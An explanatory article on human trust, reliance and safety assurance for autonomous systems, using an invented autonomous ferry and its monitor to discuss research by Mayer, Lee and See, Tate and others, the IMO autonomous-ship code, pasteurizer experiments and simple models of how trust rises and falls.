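# Trust and assurance when autonomous systems behave in ways nobody anticipated

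## What do trust, assurance and the anticipated envelope mean?

An autonomous system is a machine that can act with little or no human supervision. Many autonomous ships, cars and aircraft still have a monitor, a person who watches them and can step in. Psychologists and human-factors engineers study why people leave a machine in control or take control back. Safety engineers study what evidence would justify giving the machine control in the first place. The two groups often mean different things by "trust", which causes the most trouble when a machine does something its designers did not foresee.

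### A ferry and its monitor

An invented passenger ferry crosses an 1,800-metre strait 40 times a day at 3 metres a second, so each crossing takes ten minutes. Cameras and radar feed a learned detector, a program that engineers trained on labelled examples to pick out boats, buoys and swimmers. A planning program uses the detector's output to set course and speed, and a conventional autopilot works the rudder and propellers. The owner has permission to run the ferry by day and night, in winds of up to 12 metres a second and with visibility of at least 500 metres.

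One operator monitors the ferry from the bridge. She can take the helm by moving a lever, though on most days she hardly touches it. This is shared control, in which a person and a machine both hold authority over the same task, either together or in turn.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party is willing because she expects the other to do something that matters to her, and she remains willing whether or not she can watch or control the other.

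Vulnerability means having something to lose. If the monitor could correct any error instantly and without effort, she would have nothing to lose, whatever the ferry did. Mayer and colleagues would describe that as cooperation without trust. Her lever gives her some protection, but how much varies over the crossing. The ferry covers 30 metres in ten seconds, which hardly matters in the middle of the strait but matters a great deal 20 metres from the pier.

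Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff know what he will do, so nobody risks telling him. A ferry that always comes in too fast on a southerly wind is just as predictable, and the monitor takes the helm whenever that wind blows. Mayer and colleagues also borrow a distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A passenger who boards without considering what might go wrong has confidence, while the monitor, who has considered using the lever and decided not to, has trust.

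Mayer and colleagues wrote the 1995 definition for a trusted party whom others see as acting with volition, which does not fit a ferry. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of the research on people and automated machines, let the trusted "agent" be either a person or a machine. They cited evidence that people respond socially to technology, and experiments showing that researchers could measure trust in machines consistently and that this trust affected what people did. Trust in the ferry is therefore the monitor's willingness to be vulnerable to its actions, based on an expectation of how it will act, and does not require the ferry to have good intentions.

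Lee and See would object to "willingness" because it describes an intention, and they define trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both definitions keep trust separate from the act that may follow it.

That act of leaving the machine in control or not is reliance. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A monitor who distrusts the ferry may leave it in control because a passenger has collapsed and she has no hands free, or because she trusts her own docking even less. Another may trust it fully and still steer by hand because engaging the automation for the last 50 metres isn't worth the effort. Lee and See name workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine as other factors that affect reliance. A log of lever movements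 therefore records reliance but is only weak evidence about trust.

Calibration is the match between the monitor's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. How the monitor arrives at her level of trust is a separate question from whether that level is right.

A company may also prefer not to leave this to her judgment. Suppose its rules say that after two hard dockings in one day she must steer by hand until an engineer has inspected the ferry. This rule is a trust mechanism, a procedure that adjusts a system's authority during operation based on how the system behaves. Either a person or a program can carry out such a procedure.

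### Trustworthiness and assurance

So far everything has concerned the monitor. Trustworthiness concerns the ferry, though not the ferry alone. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research corporation that works for the US government, proposed a definition with three criteria. On the account that Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, gives, a system is trustworthy to the extent that:

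1. it dependably does its intended job well when people employ it correctly;
2. it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly;
3. the people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The third criterion is unusual because it makes trustworthiness a property of the machine together with its intended users, so a well-built machine can fail it. Tate's example is a car that drives itself for hours and then needs a bored driver to act decisively at once. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. But in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients' outcomes were worse overall.

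A person's trust in a system can easily differ from how trustworthy the system is. Suppose the ferry's detector misses kayaks at dusk, and no kayak has crossed its path at dusk in the 90 days since the service began. The monitor has watched 3,600 good crossings. Her trust is sincere and rests on a long record, but that record doesn't include the one situation in which the ferry would fail. Lee and See cite a similar real case in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground.

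A system can also be trustworthy before anyone has good reason to say so. Suppose a new ferry's true rate of dangerous errors is one in 100,000 crossings, and errors occur independently of one another. It completes 200 trial crossings without a dangerous error, a result it had a 99.8 per cent chance of achieving. A much worse ferry, with one dangerous error in 1,000 crossings, would still have about an 82 per cent chance of the same result (0.999 to the power of 200). An authority that has only the trial to go on can barely tell the two apart, so it doesn't yet have good reason to call the first ferry trustworthy, though it may well be.

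It lacks assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. ("Confidence" here means a degree of belief that evidence supports, not the unthinking confidence of Luhmann's passenger.) Tate compares the present state of machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. In his scheme, the level of assurance depends on whose trust the system needs, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much confidence the evidence supports. Assurance is also tied to a context, so permission to sail in winds of 12 metres per second does not cover winds of 15.

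Assurance does not guarantee trustworthiness either. Good evidence can support a false conclusion, so an authority that approved the ferry after a careful trial may have acted reasonably even though the ferry could not detect kayaks.

Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Different audiences need different arguments. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might still have persuaded the public. Similarly, he says that the commander who deploys a system needs assurance, while the goal for the operator who uses it is appropriate reliance. He therefore rejects talk of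 "building trust in" to a machine. Designers can build a more trustworthy ferry in their workshop, but gaining the monitor's trust and the regulator's confidence takes further work with the monitor and the regulator.

### Systems that stay the same and systems that change

In a fixed system, the rule that maps inputs to actions does not change after approval. The rule can be complex: the ferry's autopilot turns the rudder further in a crosswind than in still air, and its planner averages the wind over the past minute, but the same sequence of readings always produces the same command. In an adaptive system, the rule changes after approval, through learning, updates or the reallocation of tasks.

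These kinds of change differ in how much chance anyone has to examine the new rule before passengers depend on it. If the owner installs a new detector overnight, the ferry is a fixed system between updates, and the night in port gives time for a check. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026 that provides for such checks. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), calls for an additional survey after major modifications, including software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. It would not bind the invented ferry. It covers only cargo ships and is voluntary for now, and a mandatory version should follow in 2032 at the earliest, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a company that certifies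 ships.

A ferry that learns under way leaves no pause for anyone to review what it has learned. If its software adjusts the detector after every near miss, the rule in use by late afternoon is one that nobody examined that morning, and it may have been replaced by the time an investigator asks for it.

A human-machine team can also reallocate tasks by itself. Suppose the ferry's software estimates how busy the monitor is, takes over the lookout while she talks to the harbour office, and gives her the docking when she is free. Even if none of the programs change, the team's behaviour will vary, because the division of labour varies and nobody on board has chosen it.

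All of these systems are fixed in the sense that a learning program or an allocation program itself follows an unchanging rule. That is of little help to an authority whose evidence concerned how the ferry steered on the day of the test. More importantly, even when a ferry's software is frozen, the person monitoring it learns, and Tate notes that the relation between operator and machine shifts with familiarity and observed behaviour. By his third criterion, the trustworthiness of the pair can therefore change while the machine stays the same.

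### The anticipated envelope

Designers cannot describe everything that might happen on a strait, so they write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For the ferry, these include limits on wind and visibility. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), researchers at the University of York, place this domain in a picture of nested regions in their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

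The outermost region, W, is the world, meaning all the data the system could possibly meet. C, the operational design domain, lies inside W. M is the part of C that the learned model covers, and it is smaller than C because the training data never cover the whole domain. M also contains regions, which Hodge and colleagues label B, where the model is wrong because of its structure or training. In symbols, B ⊂ M ⊂ C ⊂ W, and the learned model is reliable only in the part of M outside B.

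Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C, since nobody intended the car to encounter one. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. A third sign falls into B if the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model cannot recognize that sign. Keeping the car in Europe deals with the Chinese sign, and more training images may deal with the rare one. The sign in B requires a change to the model or its training, and it is easy to overlook because the overall score is good.

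On the strait, a gale lies outside C. A kayak at dusk is inside C but outside M if the training images hardly contained one. A yellow buoy that the finished detector misses, despite appearing in hundreds of training images, is in B. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold once a system leaves its domain. Their picture shows that staying inside the domain does not guarantee safety either, because the kayak and the buoy both appear in fine weather, within every written limit. For a vehicle with unlimited scope, C grows until it equals W, so nothing counts as outside the domain and the whole difficulty lies in the gap between C and M.

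The anticipated envelope is the set of conditions and behaviours that the designers considered and gathered evidence for. It is narrower than the operational design domain in that it leaves out conditions that the written limits allow but nobody has evidence for, such as a kayak at dusk. It is also wider, because it includes planned departures from the domain. IMO's code, for example, provides for a "fallback state", a predefined condition that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its limits. If a gale blows up and a ferry holds its position in the lee of the shore, as its designers planned and tested, it has left its operational design domain but is still behaving as anticipated.

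The IMO code also distinguishes each system's operational design domain from the "operational envelope" of the ship as a whole. The operational envelope is a written description of what the ship can and cannot do, so it is closer to C than to the anticipated envelope. If a camera fails, the detector may be outside its domain while the radar keeps the ship within its envelope. The code calls this a degraded state. A ship is in an unsafe state if it is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

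### Three routes to unanticipated behaviour

The surroundings can leave the envelope while the ferry stays the same. Fog may be thicker than anyone allowed for, or an owner may move the ferry to another harbour. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several forms of such shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. For example, the harbour authority might decide that a flashing yellow light, which used to mark a work boat, now marks divers. Out-of-distribution detection, the family of methods that flag inputs unlike those a learned model was trained or tested on, can flag the night images, but it has nothing unusual to detect in the yellow light because only the light's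 meaning has changed.

Updates, learning, reallocation, wear and faults can all change the system while the strait stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list faults such as blurred cameras, mountings that begin to vibrate, and a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A lens crusted with salt is harder to classify. The software still follows the same rule from image to rudder, so the ferry counts as fixed, but the ferry as a whole now responds differently to the same buoy. Hodge and colleagues treat such faults as shifts in the input data, while an engineer who counts everything on the ferry as part of the system would say that the system has changed. Which label is used matters less than whether anybody gathered evidence about how the ferry behaves with a dirty lens.

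An unaltered ferry in ordinary conditions can also do something nobody modelled. The holes in region B are one source of this. Another is interactions between sound parts. IMO's code calls the result "systemic failure", a term that covers flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions among its elements. Suppose the planner slows the ferry whenever a dinghy comes within 100 metres, and a timetable program raises the speed whenever the ferry runs late. Engineers tested both programs, and each met its specification. On a calm Sunday with a dozen dinghies out, the ferry slows, falls behind, speeds up, meets the next dinghy and slows again, until it is lurching across the channel in front of other traffic. Freezing the software would have made no difference, since the software never changed. A check on the inputs would have little to flag, because the weather is within limits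 and the detector knows every kind of dinghy present well. Run-time assurance, in which a checked monitoring program and a backup controller override an unverified controller before the system reaches an unsafe state, might still stop the ferry in time, because it monitors where the ferry is heading, whatever the cause.

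## How does a human monitor decide how far to trust the machine?

When the ferry starts lurching among the dinghies, the monitor has seconds to decide whether to take the helm. She has no time to read the planner's code, and her manual doesn't cover dinghies and late timetables. Lee and See argue that trust matters most in situations like this. People need little of it in a stable job with good procedures, but they need more when a machine is too complex to understand fully or when no procedure covers the situation, because trust then guides their choices in place of knowledge.

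### The evidence a monitor uses

Lee and See sort the evidence about a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as how many of a ferry's dockings this month were smooth. Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. For example, the monitor may know that the ferry's planner averages the wind over a minute and so reacts late to gusts. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether its owner uses it as they intended. If they designed the ferry for a sheltered harbour, the monitor has less reason to trust it on an open strait. A ferry has no goodwill, but Lee and See point out that it embodies its designers' intentions, which may suit her needs more or less well.

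People also reason from one kind of evidence to another. A run of smooth dockings suggests a well-designed controller, and a controller designed for this strait ought to dock smoothly. Trust weakens when what the monitor sees contradicts such an inference. It is also more fragile when it rests on only one kind of evidence. Lee and See cite research on couples in which trust based on a partner's motives was sturdier than trust based only on reliable behaviour.

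Evidence about how a system was developed can fill gaps in a good record. If the monitor knew that the training images included hardly any kayaks, she would learn more from that about how the system might handle a kayak at dusk than from her 3,600 good crossings. But such evidence is hard to get, because few owners brief their crews on training data, and nobody can warn her about a blind spot that a learned detector's own engineers have missed.

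### Reasoning, comparison and feeling

A monitor could calculate how far to trust the machine by estimating the chance of a bad docking and weighing the damage against the effort of steering by hand. Lee and See call this the analytic process. They think it is better at describing how much trust would be reasonable than how people come to trust, since experienced decision-makers seldom calculate or compare every option.

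Judging by analogy takes less effort. The monitor places the ferry in a category she already has a view of ("this yard builds sound boats") or applies a rule ("it copes with anything but a southerly"). Other people's opinions also influence this judgement. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but rumours that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Trust of this kind can collapse in abnormal situations, because a rule about normal operation gives no assurance about abnormal operation. This is a serious weakness because the monitor's job is to notice when operation stops being normal.

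In Lee and See's account, feeling has the strongest influence on trust, and it affects reasoning more than reasoning affects it. Their main evidence comes from a gambling task. Healthy players began to avoid the risky choices before they could say which ones were risky, and their skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, rose in anticipation. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but played much worse, responding to immediate prospects and neglecting long-term losses. The players were not supervising a machine, so applying these results to a ship's bridge is an inference. Some support comes from a boiler operator quoted by Lee and See, who used to judge the furnace by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy once computers had moved him away from it. A ferry monitor in a quiet, enclosed bridge may have lost the same kind of cue.

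### The loop between trust and reliance

The monitor's trust affects what she does next, which in turn affects what she can learn about the machine. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop. If she leaves the ferry in control, she sees it dock and her trust can grow. If she takes the helm instead, she learns little about how well the ferry would have docked, so her trust may stay low even after an engineer has repaired it.

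Whether a monitor can check a machine without relying on it depends on what the machine does. On a ship, for example, a detector draws boxes around other vessels on a screen, and the monitor can check those boxes against the view from the window while she steers by hand. But she can watch a docking controller work only by letting it dock the ship. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust in such controllers does not fully recover after their reliability improves.

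When people trust a machine highly, they watch it less, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. Lee and See add that a small difference in initial trust can grow into a large one. Even if neither misreads what they see, one person may turn on the automation, see it work and trust it more, while a slightly warier colleague steers by hand and never learns that it works.

### The pasteurizer experiments

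Much of the experimental evidence comes from people running a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Muir and Moray (1996) reported two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation to repeat the work, and describes the task in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the heating by hand, but can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurize as much milk as possible without emptying the vat.

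Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it and ran it by hand when they did not, and they watched it less the more they trusted it. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but, according to Lee and See, not to other, independent controllers. Lee and See also report from the same work that a machine's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust, and that a small fault with unpredictable results harms trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can learn to correct for a constant error, such as a pump that always runs 10 per cent fast.

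Muir had expected trust in machines to grow as trust between couples does, from predictability to dependability and finally to faith that the partner will cope with whatever comes. In the experiment the order was reversed, with faith the best predictor of an operator's overall trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See explain this by the information people had at each point. An operator who has read a description of the plant knows its purpose before seeing how it performs, so trust has to start with that purpose. On their view there are no fixed stages, and a ferry monitor who reads the brochure before her first crossing would also begin with something like faith.

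Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and trained each of them for at least eight sessions. Each student then ran nine versions of the plant, four times each. The pump either delivered the requested rate exactly, ran 10 per cent too high, or varied at random around the requested rate. Its display was either accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. After each run, the students marked their trust on a 100-millimetre line. Lee dropped the data from three students who let the plant crash, which left nine, one fewer than she had calculated she needed.

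Average trust was 83 with an honest display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Pump errors had no significant effect on overall trust, whereas Muir and Moray had found that both kinds of error affected it. The students may not have noticed the pump errors. Nine of the 12 reported that errors existed but could not tell pump errors from display errors, and at the default flow of 20 litres a second the random pump error had a standard deviation of only 0.4 litres. The order in which trust developed did not replicate either. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point she tested, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. However, at some of those points the students' ratings of predictability and dependability rose and fell together so closely that data from nine people can hardly settle which came first. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation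 trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, took the failed replication as a reason to repeat the original experiment again.

Jieun Lee's students also left the pump on automatic for about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original study. She suggests two explanations, which her data cannot separate: people had grown used to automation in the intervening decades, and the students found manual control so hard that they lacked confidence in themselves.

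### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Experiments support the second of those explanations. John Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant that had three automatic controllers. Lee also published on the subject with Moray in 1992 and 1994, and was later the first author of the Lee and See review.

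In the first experiment, faults affected trust over several trials instead of all at once. In the second, operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Their choice between manual and automatic control was related to the combination of the two ratings. As Lee and See summarize the result, operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, and those with low self-confidence leaned towards the automatic controller. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment with different faults. In the fourth, operators seeking information checked the controllers they distrusted more often than those they trusted.

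John Lee used a time-series model to predict what an operator does in one trial, partly from earlier trials. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Lee and See quote nearly the same range when they discuss how trust changes over time, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share explained by trust alone. Some of the model's success may also come from habit, since operators tend to repeat what they did in the last trial.

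Suppose the ferry's monitor rates her trust in its docking at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she simply compares this with her rating of her own docking, she should leave the ferry in control when her own rating is 0.40 and take the lever when it is 0.80. The ferry is the same in both cases, so an owner who wants to know why one monitor takes over more often than another should ask about both ratings.

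Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied each participant's own behaviour and performed exactly as well, yet people still had more confidence in themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. A monitor with 20 years on the strait might stop trusting the ferry after an error that a newcomer would overlook.

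### How trust changes over time

The simplest mathematical models treat trust as a number that moves part of the way towards a target after each experience. Lee and See report that a first-order equation of this kind fits the pasteurizer data. A fault's effect on trust is largest right away and then fades exponentially.

For the ferry, let T be the monitor's trust, between 0 and 1, and let each crossing count as one experience. The following rates are invented:

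- after a successful crossing, trust moves 5 per cent of the way to 1, so the new T = T + 0.05 × (1 − T);
- after a failure, trust moves 30 per cent of the way to 0, so the new T = 0.70 × T.

When a monitor with a trust of 0.80 sees the ferry hit the pier, her trust drops to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. Each good crossing then closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, so the first raises her trust only to 0.582. After 15 good crossings her trust is 1 − 0.44 × 0.95¹⁵ = 0.796, and the 16th takes it to 0.806. At ten minutes a crossing, she needs two hours and forty minutes of faultless crossings to regain the trust she lost in one bad docking.

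In this model, trust depends on the order of successes and failures as well as their totals. One failure followed by 16 successes leaves trust at 0.81, while 16 successes followed by one failure leave it at 0.64. Two monitors who have seen the same numbers of successes and failures can therefore trust the machine differently if one saw the failure more recently.

Over many crossings, average trust settles where the gains balance the losses. If each crossing fails independently with probability p, this average is 0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.30p]. It is 0.94 with one failure in 100 crossings and 0.60 with one in ten. The scale measures the monitor's willingness to be vulnerable, not the probability of a good crossing, so trust of 0.60 isn't too low just because nine crossings in ten succeed.

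Now suppose she steers by hand whenever her trust is below 0.60, so she doesn't always see how the ferry performs. A monitor who starts at 0.80 falls to 0.56 after the failure, takes the helm and stops seeing the ferry dock itself. Her trust stays at 0.56 because she never sees the 16 successes she needs to recover. A colleague who starts at 0.88 falls to 0.616, leaves the ferry in control and is back at her old level after 23 good crossings. The gap of 0.08 in their initial trust determines whether they keep letting the ferry steer itself, as we would expect from Lee and See's loop.

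In the equations, first impressions wear off quickly, because every success that two monitors both see reduces the difference in their trust by 5 per cent. But in experiments that Lee and See review, early unreliability had a lasting effect, and trust held up better when a reliable system got worse than when an unreliable one got better. The loop may also explain this finding, because people who have stopped using a machine have little chance to notice that it has improved.

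The equations also treat every failure alike. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, which somebody repairs, from chronic ones such as a software bug. Trust falls after an acute failure and then recovers. With a chronic failure, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, and then it can rise even though the fault remains. Once a monitor has worked out that the ferry always docks badly in a southerly wind, she may trust it more on other days than she did when the bad dockings seemed random. No fixed pair of rates can capture that change, because it comes from how she explains the failures.

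### People who lose trust quickly and people who gain it quickly

The ferry example gave failure six times the weight of success. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tested whether real supervisors react so unequally. Each of their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. Participants could only widen the robots' formation, which made it move faster, or narrow it, which made it better at confirming survivors. They also had to do subtractions, so they could not watch the search all the time. After a one-minute practice, each participant completed two full sessions. The researchers fitted their models to the first session and tested them on the second.

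Communication in the model is intermittent, as it is on many real systems. The robots report the share of survivors found only when it has changed enough since the last report, and the model registers the supervisor's adjustments only when they are large enough. This saves bandwidth and attention, but between reports the supervisor's trust is based on old information.

Performance P compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark that the researchers derived from the results since the session began. Trust then follows the rule

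T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G,

where A, B and G are numbers fitted to the data. An ordinary linear model uses one set of numbers throughout, so good and bad news of equal size move trust equally far. Williams and colleagues used a switched linear model, which has one set for when performance is below the benchmark and another for when it is at or above it. (Further sets keep trust from running past 0 or 100 per cent.) The ferry rule is a special case with B = 0. Its A is 0.95 and its G 0.05 after a success, and they change to 0.70 and 0 after a failure.

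A determines how fast trust moves, since trust closes a share 1 − A of the distance to its target in each time step. On this basis the researchers sorted participants into three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of participants | Distance closed per step, poor performance | Distance closed per step, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
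| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The pessimists' trust moved about four times as fast when the search went badly as when it went well. The optimists' trust moved about seven times as fast when the search went well as when it went badly. The ambivalent majority's trust moved at similar speeds in both cases, but their weight B on performance was 2.7 times as large for poor performance as for good. The common saying that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain therefore fits about a third of these people well and does not fit the optimists at all.

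Only four participants were optimists, though. The percentages correspond to groups of 29, 16 and 4, or 49 people in total, so two of the 51 participants seem to be missing from the clustering. The pessimists' numbers are also hard to interpret because their B is negative, which on its own would mean that worse performance raises trust. The model may be fitting a general drift in their ratings more than a reaction to the robots.

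Williams and colleagues looked for clusters because a model fitted to everyone predicted some individuals badly, while a model fitted to one person could fit the first session too closely and fail on the second, when people responded differently. Each cluster model had a smaller maximum error than the model for everyone, and the pessimistic and optimistic cluster models also had smaller maximum errors than the individual models. The researchers hope that a machine could assign a new supervisor to a cluster and estimate her trust with few questions. Since people's responses changed between two sessions on the same day's task, a cluster assigned in a monitor's first week may not describe her a year later.

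Driving research suggests that some bad experiences have little lasting effect on trust. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) studied drivers who did not have to watch their automated car but had to take over when it asked. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust fell right after such a request but otherwise kept rising as the drivers experienced more faultless driving. In the ferry model's terms, these requests counted for much less than a 30 per cent loss. One possible reason is that a request to take over, unlike a crash into the pier, shows that the car gives notice when it reaches a limit.

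### Measuring trust, and why ratings and behaviour disagree

All these models need a numerical measure of trust, and the most direct way to get one is to ask people. Jieun Lee used single questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?", along with separate questions about its competence, predictability and dependability. Williams and colleagues gave participants a 14-item questionnaire before each session to set a starting level. During the session, participants reported each rise or fall in trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

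Frequently asking monitors how much they trust the machine interrupts their work, and the form of the answer can shape the data. If each report can change the rating by only 5 points, a drop like the ferry monitor's from 0.80 to 0.56 would take about five reports, so a sudden loss of trust could look gradual in the record. Scales of general attitude can also identify the wrong people as careless monitors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

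Researchers can instead record behaviour, such as time in automatic mode, manual interventions, or how often a person checks the machine. This doesn't interrupt anybody, but it measures reliance rather than trust, and the two are only loosely related. In Jieun Lee's experiment, the correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31, so each accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance in the other. The correlation between trust and the number of manual pump commands was stronger, at −0.48.

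Even these figures may overstate how far a change in trust changes what a person does. They pool 324 ratings from nine people. Three of the nine always ran the pump by hand, and another three always left it on automatic. Those six never varied their time on automatic, so it cannot have followed changes in their trust. A pooled correlation can arise because more trusting people use automation more, even if no individual's use changes when their trust does. An owner who hopes to influence a particular monitor needs to know how one person's use of automation changes with that person's trust.

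Besides workload and the effort of engaging a machine, Lee and See give less obvious reasons why people's reliance on a machine may not match their trust in it. An operator may hand control to a machine she doubts, and accept worse results for a while, to learn how it behaves. She may also intend to use the automation but set it up wrongly. Responsibility also affects reliance. In an experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant, participants could delegate control of the pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same program ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when they thought the other party was a machine. The researchers suggested that people share responsibility with a human colleague but feel solely responsible when they delegate to a machine.

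People's ratings of a machine can even contradict their behaviour. Lee and See report that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were then more likely to reject the automated aids' help. On the ferry, a monitor may give the docking controller 90 out of 100 on the company's questionnaire and still keep her hand on the lever at every pier, because she would be the one to explain a collision.

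## Why would a fixed system need no trust mechanism when an adaptive one does?

Some engineers would say that if an autonomous ferry's software never changes, its monitor doesn't need to adjust her trust after every crossing. The owner can measure how often the ferry fails before it carries any passengers, then tell the monitor which situations to handle herself. On this view, only a ferry that keeps learning needs someone to keep revising how much it may do alone.

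### The case for leaving a fixed system alone

That view depends on three premises:

1. Testing before service can establish how often a fixed system fails.
2. The estimate stays valid, because the system that carries passengers is the one that passed the tests.
3. The monitor can learn how the system behaves, and what she learns stays true.

If all of this holds, nothing that happens in service gives anyone a reason to change the system's authority, so a trust mechanism would be unnecessary. With an adaptive system, the test results and the monitor's knowledge may both be out of date.

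Simple, deterministic automation always responds to the same instruction in the same way, so its users form a mental model that they trust, and they accept responsibility for the results of their instructions. If the team of human and machine has to adapt, the human does so.

Machine learning in the chain of control disrupts this arrangement in several places. If the ferry's display learns what the monitor usually looks at and hides the rest, it may hide something she needs to see before she can answer for the ferry's actions. If a learning program assigns the tasks, she no longer chooses which part of the system does what. A component that learns may also respond to an old command in a new way. For example, if the planner orders a speed of 1 metre a second but the engine controller has learned to save power by coasting, the planner starts correcting a drift that its designers never allowed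 for.

Vassev and Hinchey, in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from what its user deletes. If she deletes messages once she has read them, the filter may start blocking mail she wants. They point out that engineers cannot use model checking, which exhaustively examines a mathematical model of a system, on behaviour that nobody foresaw, and can only simulate randomly generated conditions and see what happens. They propose limiting adaptation to a range that only a human may widen. But model checking has the same limitation for fixed systems, such as the ferry that lurched among the dinghies, whose behaviour was also missing from its designers' models.

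A fixed system can still be hard for a person to predict. The ferry's detector, once frozen, is as deterministic as an old autopilot, but no human monitor can work out its answers in her head. Some of the appeal of the case for fixed systems comes from the word "fixed", which suggests "predictable".

### What a clean record can show

A deterministic program can have a failure rate even though it either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained that the program's surroundings supply an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so its errors arrive at random. The ferry's failure rate therefore depends on both the ferry and the strait.

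Suppose every crossing has the same probability p of a failure, and crossings are independent. The chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the owner needs a clean run so long that a ferry with rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small.

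For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3,000 crossings, or 75 days at 40 crossings a day. The monitor's 3,600 good crossings would support a slightly stronger claim: fewer than one failure in 1,200.

The 95 per cent describes how rarely a worse ferry would produce such a clean record, not the probability that this ferry is that good. To get a probability for the failure rate, an assessor has to assign probabilities to the possible rates before seeing the trial results, then update them using Bayes' rule. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people commonly base decisions on either. With few or no failures on record, the Bayesian answer depends heavily on the assessor's initial assumptions.

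Shared control makes the record harder to interpret, because it doesn't show what the system would have done when the monitor took the helm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem in a program that overrides a car's planned path when it classifies the path as unsafe. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so assessors have to use a model to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. If the monitor took over on 300 of the 3,600 crossings because they worried her, the other 3,300 are a sample biased in the system's favor.

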